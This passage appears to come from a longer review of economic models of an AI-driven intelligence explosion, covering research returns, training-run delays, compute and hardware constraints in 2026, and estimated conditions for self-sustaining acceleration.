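In Tadepalli's model, a 1% rise in the level of AI technology raises efficiency by η% and reduces the human-only share of tasks by μ%. Progress keeps accelerating in the long run only if

λη > β and λμ > (1−σ)β

where λ describes crowding and β the growing scarcity of ideas, as before. The condition on η ensures that the AI workforce grows fast enough to offset that scarcity. The condition on μ ensures that the ceiling set by human-only tasks rises fast enough too. A surplus on one side cannot make up for a shortfall on the other.

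Neither condition depends on the number of chips, but the number of chips does affect how fast research goes at the start. With 80% of the tasks automated, doubling the chips raises research effort 1.56-fold if AI labour begins at 10 times the human staff, 1.22-fold if it begins at 100 times, and only 1.06-fold if it begins at 1,000 times. Doubling efficiency has the same effect, because AI labour is the number of chips multiplied by efficiency. Efficiency therefore matters more to a developer with scarce hardware. A developer with abundant hardware starts close to the ceiling set by the tasks AI can't yet do, so its early progress depends mostly on how quickly AI learns them.

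The number of chips can stop affecting speed if capability is the slower margin in the long run, because the tasks only humans can do then set the pace and research effort depends on the size of the human staff. If efficiency is slower, research effort ends up proportional to the hardware.

The two conditions describe what happens as technology improves without bound, so they can't be used to predict how far progress would go before reaching an efficiency limit. The model also assumes that AI never takes over the last human task, whereas most earlier models began with full automation. If AI did take over every task, the condition on capability would disappear and only the one on efficiency would remain.

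### Estimating both returns

For each condition, Tadepalli defines a return to research effort that has to exceed 1. The efficiency return is the r of earlier studies, applied to the cost of running AI systems. He divides the growth of efficiency, 0.92 a year at a continuous rate, by the growth of research staff, 0.86 a year, and gets 1.07. The 0.92 is a weighted average of four measurements that differ widely. The last column of the table shows the return each would give by itself.

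| What the measurement tracks | Efficiency gain per year | Weight | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute to run a model at a fixed score on science questions | 3.2-fold | 1/2 | 1.36 |
| Compute to train a language model to a fixed performance | 2.7-fold | 1/6 | 1.15 |
| Compute to train an image classifier to a fixed performance | 2.5-fold | 1/6 | 1.07 |
| Training gains that do not depend on scale | 1.09-fold | 1/6 | 0.10 |

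The measurement with half the weight is the only one of running costs, which are what matters in this model. It uses the prices of a few open models between April 2024 and November 2025, corrected for cheaper hardware. The figure in the last row comes from experiments by Gundlach and colleagues on the origins of algorithmic progress. It is the closest of the four to progress on fixed hardware, but it covers only the innovations they accounted for. Leaving it out and keeping the other weights in proportion would raise the return to about 1.26.

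The denominator counts only people. Including experimental compute, as Ho and Whitfill did, raises the growth of research inputs to 1.15 a year and lowers the return to 0.80. Tadepalli uses 1.15 only as the top of his range.

Estimating the capability return requires a measure of how quickly AI takes over research tasks, but no company has published a list of these tasks showing how much of each is automated. Tadepalli instead uses the time horizon measured by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. The horizon is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that an AI system completes with a 50% success rate. It has doubled every 131 days since 2023, and he attributes 46% of that growth to software. He assumes that AI can do every task shorter than the horizon and none that are longer. Based on how long people took to complete METR's test tasks, he estimates that each doubling lets AI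 take over about 60% of the work that only people could do before.

The result is a capability return of 3.45, which means that each doubling of cumulative research reduces the human-only share by a factor of 2.5 and raises the ceiling 11-fold.

This estimate rests on little data. The 60% comes from 15 tasks that took people more than four hours, the longest of which took 18.5 hours. If Tadepalli had fitted the same curve to all tasks longer than one hour, the return would have been about 1.4. With METR's slower doubling time of 196 days, measured since 2019, it would have been about 0.9. The tasks also have a clearly defined scope and automatic scoring, which much real research lacks. Ord points out that the time horizon could become infinite without AI matching human intelligence, because an infinite horizon would only mean perfect reliability on the kinds of task in the test.

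To combine these uncertainties, Tadepalli drew every input at random from a range, 200,000 times.

| | Main estimate | Median of simulations | 95% interval | Above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency return | 1.07 | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 | 56% |
| Capability return | 3.45 | 2.01 | 0.60 to 8.22 | 85% |
| Lower of the two | 1.07 | 0.99 | 0.44 to 2.21 | 49% |

The median capability return is well below the main estimate because Tadepalli's preferred values for σ and the lengths of research tasks are in the upper parts of their ranges. In 49% of the simulations, both returns exceed 1. He warns that this share is not the probability of an explosion, since it depends on ranges he chose to span the published evidence, and the data are too noisy to support a precise probability.

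He is more confident that efficiency is the likelier bottleneck, because it has the lower return in 80% of the simulations. No explosion occurs in the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency growth, while one occurs in 85% of the fifth with the fastest. Knowing the true rate of efficiency growth would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, compared with 24% for all the other inputs together.

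If the main estimates are right, the long-run acceleration would be very gradual. With the lower return of 1.07, each doubling of cumulative research eventually makes technology grow only 5% faster, and a thousandfold increase makes it grow 1.6 times as fast. Most of the speed-up would come from the arrival of the AI workforce rather than from the feedback loop that follows.

The model leaves out factors that could change the answer in either direction. AI that chose research directions better than any person would count only as more efficient at that task, so the model cannot represent an explosion driven by superhuman judgement. The model also assumes that the chips are used only to run AI researchers, so a developer could meet both conditions and still have too little computing power for experiments, or have to wait months for a better AI.

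### Waiting for the next model

On fixed hardware, the length of a training run is

T = E / (A · C)

where E is the effective compute that goes into the model, A is training efficiency and C is the physical compute that the chips deliver per day. Suppose a run takes 100 days and researchers then double training efficiency. The developer can train an equally capable model in 50 days, or put twice the effective compute into a model that again takes 100 days. It cannot do both with the same gain.

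Overlapping the training runs doesn't help. If a developer divides its chips among three runs and starts a new one every 100 days, each run takes 300 days. The developer finishes as many models a year as it would by training them one at a time, but it takes longer to produce a model that uses each new idea. Researchers can keep working during a run, although their discoveries may come too late for the model in training.

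The growth equation ignores this delay, so Ord divides progress into rounds, each lasting one generation time. Growth can then reach a vertical asymptote only if infinitely many rounds fit into a finite time and their gains add up without limit.

Suppose the first round takes six months. The table gives the total time in months under four assumptions about the later rounds.

| Length of later rounds | 10 rounds | 100 rounds | 1,000 rounds | Asymptote possible? |
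|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 6 months | 60 | 600 | 6,000 | No |
| 3 months, 2, 1.5, 1.2 and so on (6/n) | 17.6 | 31.1 | 44.9 | No |
| Each half as long as the last | 12.0 | 12.0 | 12.0 | Yes, at month 12 |
| Each half as long, but never under a quarter of a month | 12.9 | 35.4 | 260 | No |

Even if every round is shorter than the last, the total time can grow without limit. For example, if round n takes 6/n months, the rounds shrink towards zero, but too slowly for the total to stay finite.

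The size of the gain per round has surprisingly little effect on whether growth has a vertical asymptote. In one of Ord's examples, each round multiplies A by 2^A. Starting from 1, A goes to 2, then 8, then 2,048, then a number with 620 digits. If round n takes 6/n months, this growth has no vertical asymptote, because only a finite number of rounds happen before any given date. If each round takes half as long as the last, there is a vertical asymptote even when each round only adds 1 to A.

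In Tadepalli's continuous equation, acceleration sustains itself under the same condition that produces a vertical asymptote. If each generation takes some minimum time, progress can sustain its own acceleration without ever reaching an asymptote.

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, calculates how much a fixed delay slows the feedback. He defines a reproduction number that compares how much a gain in capability raises later research productivity with how quickly research gets harder. If the number is above 1, small gains lead to larger ones. Suppose it is 2 and each gain takes six months to improve research. If research gets harder at a continuous rate of 1 a year, his equation implies that a small extra gain grows 1.7-fold in a year. If research runs ten times faster but the delay stays at six months, the gain grows 3.2-fold, and at a hundred times faster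 it grows 3.9-fold. However fast research runs, the gain can't grow more than fourfold in a year, because it can at most double every six months.

More chips can therefore speed up research without speeding up the feedback much, unless they also shorten the delay. Burtsev's model is theoretical, and nobody has yet measured the reproduction number.

A minimum generation time still allows very fast progress, but long training runs are a much greater obstacle to an extreme explosion than to a moderate one. Ord notes that a constant tenfold speed-up would bring a decade of human-only progress every year. By Davidson and Houlden's measure, three years of recent progress is a thousandfold increase in effective compute, or about 1.8-fold every three months. If every generation took three months, fitting three years of progress into one would require a 5.6-fold increase per generation, and fitting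 in ten years of progress would require a 316-fold increase. With one-month generations, the required increases would be 1.8-fold and 6.8-fold.

### Spending efficiency on shorter runs

Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimates how much retraining still delays acceleration if developers keep shortening their training runs. It starts from the estimate that, after full automation, software has to double about five times before the pace of software research doubles. To double the pace of the whole loop, developers must also halve the length of a training run, which they can do by using one more doubling of efficiency to train an equally capable model in half the time. The pace then doubles after six doublings of software instead of five, so acceleration takes only about 20% longer. The proportional delay is larger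 in faster explosions. If one doubling of software would otherwise have been enough to double the pace, two are now needed.

Davidson and Houlden's estimate of five is fairly optimistic because they assume an r of about 2.5. With their median r of 1.2, software would have to double 20 times for the pace of progress to double, even without retraining. If retraining required one more doubling, it would make little difference, but only because progress would hardly accelerate anyway.

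Davidson and Houlden also added the extra doubling to their simulation. With it, the chance of three years of progress within one year went from 56% to 57%, and the chance of ten years from 17% to 19%. Retraining does not lower these figures, because the rule also works in reverse. When progress slows, the developer can let training runs get longer and put the saved efficiency into better models. However, this comparison tests only how retraining affects changes of pace. They had already allowed for training time in their estimate of the initial speed-up, which accounts for most of the three-year result.

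Forethought found much longer delays with a spreadsheet model in which full automation arrives suddenly, when training runs are still long and software research is already about ten times as fast as in 2025. The table gives the months until the model reaches infinity.

| Software doublings needed to double the pace | No retraining | First run took 30 days | First run took 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
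| 4.3 | 8 | 16 | 27 |
| 3 | 5 | 10 | 16 |
| 1.5 | 1.3 | 3.2 | 4.6 |

With a 100-day training run, retraining makes the explosion take more than three times as long. If automation is gradual instead, developers have time to shorten their runs before AI takes over all the research, so the delay should be closer to 20%. Forethought concluded that an explosion was unlikely to finish within ten months unless training runs had already become much shorter or developers could make large gains without retraining.

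Even the spreadsheet may be too favourable to an explosion. It assumes that half of the compute goes into continually training the existing model, rather than retraining from scratch, and that each day of training makes the AI researchers slightly more productive. The spreadsheet can reach infinity only because it has no separate generations, and so no minimum generation time.

The argument for shorter runs also depends on how short a run can get. Cutting a run from 100 days to one day uses up a hundredfold gain in efficiency, and cutting it to one hour uses up a 2,400-fold gain. Gains that large are conceivable within the estimated limits of software. The harder problem is that training proceeds in steps, each starting from the result of the last. If a better algorithm reduces the work in each step but not the number of steps, and each step has a minimum duration, the run eventually stops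 getting shorter. Extra chips cannot shorten it further either, so a developer would face the same minimum with a large hardware base as with a small one. Forethought assumes that developers can divide the work among enough chips, and warns that retraining could slow an explosion much more if they cannot.

### Improving a model after its main training

Some gains need no new training run. Forethought lists better prompts, better tool use, storing a model's numbers with less precision, and perhaps fine-tuning. Davidson and Houlden add removing parameters from a finished model, sending easy tasks to smaller models, and saving earlier results for reuse. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, a 2023 paper by Davidson and others that Chan and colleagues cite, states the general claim in its title.

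Many of these techniques reduce the compute needed to run a model, and Tadepalli considers this kind of efficiency the more likely bottleneck. A developer could adopt them within days and run more AI researchers on the same chips. Learning new kinds of task may more often require training a new model. If so, slow retraining would mainly delay gains in capability, and the number of AI researchers could grow for a while without much increase in the range of research tasks they can do.

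Other methods of reducing the compute needed to run AI use a lot of training compute. A developer can train a small model for much longer than usual, or train it to imitate a larger one, until it performs as well as a model that takes more compute to run. Tadepalli cites an estimate that cutting running compute tenfold in this way takes 10 to 100 times as much training compute. On fixed hardware, a 100-day training run would then take about three to 27 years. Developers would need large gains in training efficiency before they could use this method on their best models during an explosion.

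How long each loop takes thus depends on what the researchers are improving. Ord gives a range from seconds for the software around a finished model, to months for its main training, to decades for a new way of making chips. He suggests requiring leading companies to report these generation times, especially for main training and the reinforcement learning that follows it.

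## Late 2026: the hardware in place and the feedback measured so far

If an intelligence explosion began soon, it would start with roughly the chips that exist now. According to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), the largest AI data centre in November 2026 was Amazon and Anthropic's New Carlisle site. Its computing equipment could draw about 1,037 megawatts, more than the roughly 800 that the city of San Diego uses on average. SpaceX's Colossus 2 was second at 946 megawatts, and OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene was third at 824. Epoch AI estimates these figures from chip counts or images of cooling equipment and expects about 80% of them to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, so the order of the top three is uncertain.

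Power is an imperfect measure of computing capacity because newer chips do more calculations with the same electricity. Since mid-2024, the record for power at one site has doubled every ten months, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Epoch AI also finds that the record for computing capacity has doubled every seven months. The difference implies that computing capacity per watt at the largest sites has grown by about 40% a year.

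Epoch AI estimates that total computing capacity, across all sites and all the main chip designers, has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. In October 2026 it found that the capacity chip companies add each quarter grew roughly sixfold in 2023 but only about 2.5-fold a year from 2024. If additions keep growing 2.5-fold a year, growth in total capacity will fall towards that rate. There are hints of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and could reflect a lull between two generations of Nvidia chips.

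Hardware has improved faster for running AI researchers than these figures suggest. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the capacity to run AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks by themselves) grew 4.6-fold in one year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. An estimate of the AI workforce based only on raw computing capacity would miss most of that difference.

The leading developers use a minority of the world's AI chips, but their share could grow quickly. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew around fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025. The world's stock tripled in 2025. This weakens the assumption of fixed hardware, because a developer whose AI researchers were suddenly worth far more than other uses of the chips could rent or buy existing hardware. If it started with a tenth of the world's stock, it could in principle expand tenfold without any new chips.

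### Power, memory and capital

The largest site under construction that Epoch AI tracks is Microsoft's Fairwater Wisconsin, which should reach 2,263 megawatts in the second quarter of 2028. That is a little over twice New Carlisle's capacity about 18 months earlier, which implies a doubling time of 16 months instead of ten. Developers could beat this pace by enlarging other sites or starting new ones, since the fastest projects go from empty land to operation in under two years. Local opposition may stop some of these projects. Cunningham and colleagues cite a count of at least 20 American data-centre projects cancelled because of it in the first three months of 2026.

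Memory may also be a constraint. By May 2026 it made up nearly two-thirds of the component costs of AI chips, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. How fast a model writes often depends on how fast the chip can fetch numbers from memory, so a memory shortage could limit how many AI researchers could run even if there were enough processors. *Our latest work* also includes an estimate that demand for tokens, the pieces of text that models read and write, is growing much faster than the capacity to process them.

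So far, companies have found the capital to keep expanding their hardware. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that capital spending by the largest cloud companies has quadrupled since the release of GPT-4. American investment in AI data centres, hardware and networking reached 1.4% of GDP in early 2026, double its earlier share. In June, Epoch AI projected that spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter, after which they would need savings or outside money to increase spending further. In an August study of Anthropic, Epoch AI nonetheless concluded that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle.

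### How developers divide their chips

Cunningham and colleagues cite an Epoch AI estimate that 10% of the compute OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went into final training runs and 90% went into experiments, meaning any training that did not directly shape a released model. Studies of Chinese companies and of the open OLMo 3 models found similar proportions.

If that 10% had all gone into one final run, the rest would have been enough for nine more runs of the same size, or 900 experiments a hundredth as large. Whitfill and Wu assumed a third as much compute for research as for training, which would be enough for only 33 such experiments. Their source presumably counted much of the experimental training as "training". But "experiments" in the newer estimate could include very large runs for models the company never released, so the company may have run far fewer than 900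 independent tests.

Nobody outside the companies knows how much compute goes into running AI researchers, and Cunningham and colleagues found no data on it. OpenAI stated in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for running coding agents internally had grown 100-fold in six months. Since a share cannot exceed 100%, it must have started at 1% or less, but it could be almost anything today. Since September, when it published *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), Epoch AI has estimated how five leading developers use their compute, but these estimates do not come from the companies.

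The companies have published more about how much their researchers use agents. OpenAI (2026) reports that by mid-August its median researcher was using more than $600 of AI a day at customer prices, and the heaviest tenth of users more than $7,000. Before June, its agents ran for fewer total hours than its research staff worked, but by mid-August they ran for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work.

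Epoch AI finds that the value of this usage has recently doubled about once a month, which no hardware base can support for long. If agents started with 1% of research compute and their needs doubled monthly while the total stayed constant, they would need all of it in less than seven months. Well before then, the company would have to slow the growth of its AI workforce, take chips from experiments and customers, or reduce the compute each agent uses. Developers' own figures therefore show that AI labour is starting to compete seriously with other uses for chips, but they don't measure how often experiments wait for a free chip.

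### Millions of researchers on one developer's chips

Chan and colleagues estimate the workforce that existing hardware could support by dividing the tokens a developer can generate in a day by the tokens needed for a day of research. They put OpenAI's capacity at about 10^13 tokens a day. On a set of AI research tasks, models wrote an average of 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours. Dividing the first figure by the second gives

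10^13 / (5 × 10^5) = 2 × 10^7

or 20 million researchers. Allowing for a factor of ten in either direction gives a range of 2 million to 200 million.

The calculation uses all of OpenAI's capacity for running models. If the company reserved nine-tenths of that capacity for customers, the central figure would fall to 2 million. The calculation also assumes that an AI system as good as a top researcher would cost about as much to run as today's systems, and that a day of such a researcher's work would take about as many tokens as the models used in those test runs.

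OpenAI's usage figures suggest that the last assumption is optimistic. If half of its researchers use at least $600 a day and a tenth use at least $7,000, the average is at least $940, or about $300 for each eight-hour agent day. If an agent day took only 500,000 tokens, a million tokens would cost $600, compared with $20 for GPT-3.5 at its release in 2022. Agents doing real research must therefore process far more text than the estimate assumes, although much of it is text they read, which takes less compute than text they write. If a day of real work needs 100 times the compute, the same chips could run 200,000 researchers instead of 20 million, still many times the thousands of people a leading company employs.

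Such a workforce would quickly run short of experiments, since two million AI researchers sharing the 900 small experiments in the earlier example would have one for every 2,200 of them. Chan and colleagues say the evidence is mixed on whether this shortage would prevent an explosion. They accept Whitfill and Wu's result that an explosion looks impossible if useful experiments must grow in proportion to frontier training runs, but they consider it unclear whether experiments must grow that way. Their co-authors include Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic, who have access to their companies' internal data.

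Chan and colleagues calculate how fast progress might accelerate after full automation, setting experiments aside. They average Ho and Whitfill's estimates for three fields of AI research, which gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. Each doubling of efficiency then takes about 76% as long as the one before. If the first takes 4.5 months, nine doublings take 17 months, after which progress is more than ten times as fast as at the start.

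This result depends heavily on a λ above 1, which Ho and Whitfill consider unrealistic. With the same r of about 1.4 but a λ of 1, the tenfold acceleration takes about 23 months. With the crowding exponent of 0.6 that Davidson and Houlden used, it takes about three years. The estimate of r also comes from years when hardware was growing. If fixed hardware cut r to a third of that value, as Ho and Whitfill suggest, progress would slow from the first doubling.

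### A condition that applies before full automation

Most of the models so far describe what happens once AI does all the research. Cunningham and colleagues instead derive a condition for self-sustaining acceleration that researchers can check while people still do part of the work. It is a product of three elasticities, each of which measures the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%:

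r · u · v > 1

r is the return to research effort, which combines human staff, experiments and AI researchers. u is how much research effort rises when AI systems become 1% more capable, and v is how much more capable they become when algorithmic efficiency rises by 1%. The product of the three is the effect of one pass through the feedback loop, in which better AI increases research effort, more research improves algorithms, and better algorithms improve AI.

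If AI does all the research and each doubling of efficiency doubles the workforce, u times v equals 1 and the condition reduces to r > 1. A shortage of experiments would lower u, because a more capable AI could then add less to research. The condition therefore accounts for the hardware bottleneck without a figure for σ. But u may fall as AI labour becomes abundant, so meeting the condition once does not guarantee that acceleration will last.

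Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test results into one score. They assume that efficiency and research effort both triple every year, so r is 1. In Epoch AI's data, doubling training compute raises the index by about 4.5 points. If better algorithms have the same effect as more compute, raising the index by one point requires about 15% more efficiency, which takes about 15% more research effort when r is 1. Acceleration can therefore sustain itself only if each additional point makes research at least 15% more productive.

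Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 together with its coding agent, Claude Code. Early studies found no clear productivity gain from AI at that time. Anthropic's staff later estimated that Claude made them four times as productive. The observed gain is therefore about 9% per point, compounded, which is 60% of what the condition requires.

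### How far the two numbers could move

Both figures are rough, and Cunningham and colleagues describe the result as a back-of-the-envelope calculation. The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Required gain per point | Observed gain per point |
|---|---|---|
| Main calibration | 15% | 9% |
| Efficiency grows tenfold a year instead of threefold | 7% | 9% |
| Running AI researchers is 5% of research spending and grows 100-fold in six months | 21% | 9% |
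| Staff become 1.4 to 2 times as productive, not 4 times | 15% | 2% to 4% |
| The fourfold gain applies only to labour, a third of research effort | 15% | 3% |

The second row uses the 2026 estimate for all software progress, which alone reverses the conclusion. The third row assumes that research effort is growing faster than in the main calibration, so the same progress implies a lower return and the threshold moves the other way.

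The last two rows concern the observed gain. The fourfold figure is a self-assessment from the system card of another model, Claude Mythos Preview, and Cunningham and colleagues think it is very likely too high. In a METR survey, technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. Research effort also includes experiments, which AI does not make more plentiful, so a gain in productivity at human tasks does not raise research effort by the same factor. With hardware fixed, 3% is probably more accurate than 9%, though the one-third share assigned to labour is a guess based on how companies divide their spending.

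An average over 16 points could, however, hide a recent rise. If the whole fourfold gain came during the last eight points, the recent rate would be 17% per point, above the threshold. Newer models do appear to contribute more. According to Chan and colleagues, Anthropic reports that AI completed 26% of its research and development work under only broad human supervision in August 2026, up from 1% in March. Cunningham and colleagues cite a comparison in which Mythos Preview made better research decisions than people 64% of the time in April 2026, whereas models from 2025 matched people.

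A METR experiment suggests a smaller benefit from giving AI researchers more compute. Agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small open language model. Human contributors need roughly $2,500 of labour for each 1% of speed-up. The agents found their first improvements more cheaply, but their progress levelled off after they had spent a few thousand dollars on a run. On this task, a developer with ten times the chips would have gained little by letting the same agents work ten times as long. This result comes from a single run on one small problem, and a more capable agent might keep finding improvements for longer.

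Better estimates would need data that only the companies have. Cunningham and colleagues ask for the companies' spending on staff, experiments and AI researchers, the training compute of models released since 2024, and the share of technical advances that AI produced. They would also like a randomized trial of how much research productivity rises when staff get a more capable model. A cheaper option is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with both. Their answers could give a first idea of whether staff or chips are scarcer, without revealing anything about a company's methods.

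### When hardware can grow

So far, r below 1 has meant that an explosion fizzles out. With growing hardware it need not. In the growth equation with full automation, suppose the chips that run AI researchers increase at a steady rate g. Progress then settles at the rate where the growing workforce exactly offsets the increasing difficulty of research:

growth rate of efficiency = g · r / (1 − r)

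| r | Efficiency gain per year if chips grow 2.5-fold | If chips grow 3.3-fold |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.5-fold | 1.7-fold |
| 0.5 | 2.5-fold | 3.3-fold |
| 0.67 | 6-fold | 11-fold |
| 0.8 | 39-fold | 119-fold |

With λ = 1, progress gets most of the way to these rates in about two years. An r of 0.8 would therefore produce extremely fast progress for as long as hardware kept growing at the recent pace, even though progress would slow down on fixed hardware. Growing hardware thus makes the exact threshold of 1 less important. With an r of 0.3, however, AI researchers would improve software more slowly than people do now.

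The growth of hardware could itself depend on AI. Cunningham and colleagues add this to their condition using the 2026 model by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, in which AI raises output and some of that output pays for more compute. Leaving out the similar effect of data, the condition becomes

r·u·v + y·v + y·v·r·s > 1

where y is the percentage rise in revenue from a 1% rise in capability and s is compute's share of research effort. The first term is the software loop. The second is the loop in which revenue pays for larger training runs, and the third is the one in which it pays for more experiments and AI researchers.

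The software loop is about 0.6 in the main calibration. If s is two-thirds, the condition holds once each point on the index raises revenue by about 4%. AI companies' revenue has grown around threefold a year. If the index rises 15 points in a year and higher capability causes all of the growth, revenue rises 7% per point, which is above that threshold. But companies may also be winning customers for other reasons, and they still finance most of their spending from investors. The calculation also assumes that chip prices do not rise with demand. Cunningham and colleagues have not estimated this version of the condition and list it as future work.

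AI can also improve the chips themselves. It already helps engineers with chip design, and Chan and colleagues suggest that it could speed up the robotics needed to automate chip production. In the model by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, two fields that help each other can accelerate together even if neither could do so alone. Let a be the percentage by which the speed of software progress rises when software improves by 1%, and d the same for hardware. Let b and c be the effects of each field on the other. If a and d are both below 1, joint acceleration requires

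(1 − a)(1 − d) < b · c

If a and d are both 0.8, the left-hand side is 0.04, so a 1% improvement in either field only has to speed up progress in the other by slightly more than 0.2%. The closer each field is to sustaining itself, the smaller this effect has to be.

Growing hardware may also change what researchers look for. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that past algorithms worked best at large scale partly because developers expected to have more compute every year, and so had little reason to look for methods that got more out of small training runs. AI researchers on a fixed hardware base would have a strong incentive to find such methods. If this is right, past progress makes improvement on fixed hardware look harder than it would be.

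### How late the new chips would arrive

None of these conditions includes construction time, which is years for new hardware. Suppose AI researchers design a chip twice as good as today's on their first day, and companies need two years to make and install it in large numbers. If software efficiency doubles every 4.5 months, the rate Chan and colleagues use, it improves about 40-fold in those two years. A faster AI workforce would further widen the gap between software and hardware improvements.

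Chips that companies ordered earlier would keep arriving during an intelligence explosion, but they would add little to a fast one. Fitting three years of recent progress into one year takes about ten doublings of effective compute, and hardware growing 3.3-fold a year supplies 1.7 of them. Hardware growth matters more over a longer period. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* assumes, in its rapid scenario, that training compute grows 10,000-fold in a decade before power and other limits stop it, while algorithms improve a billionfold. Without a software feedback loop, the paper projects that algorithms would improve only about a thousandfold, less than the gain from hardware.

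New hardware would therefore matter most if software progress alone were too slow. If a shortage of experiments limited research to ten times today's pace, two years of chip growth at 3.3-fold a year would raise that limit to about 100 times today's pace, provided developers kept frontier training runs the same size.
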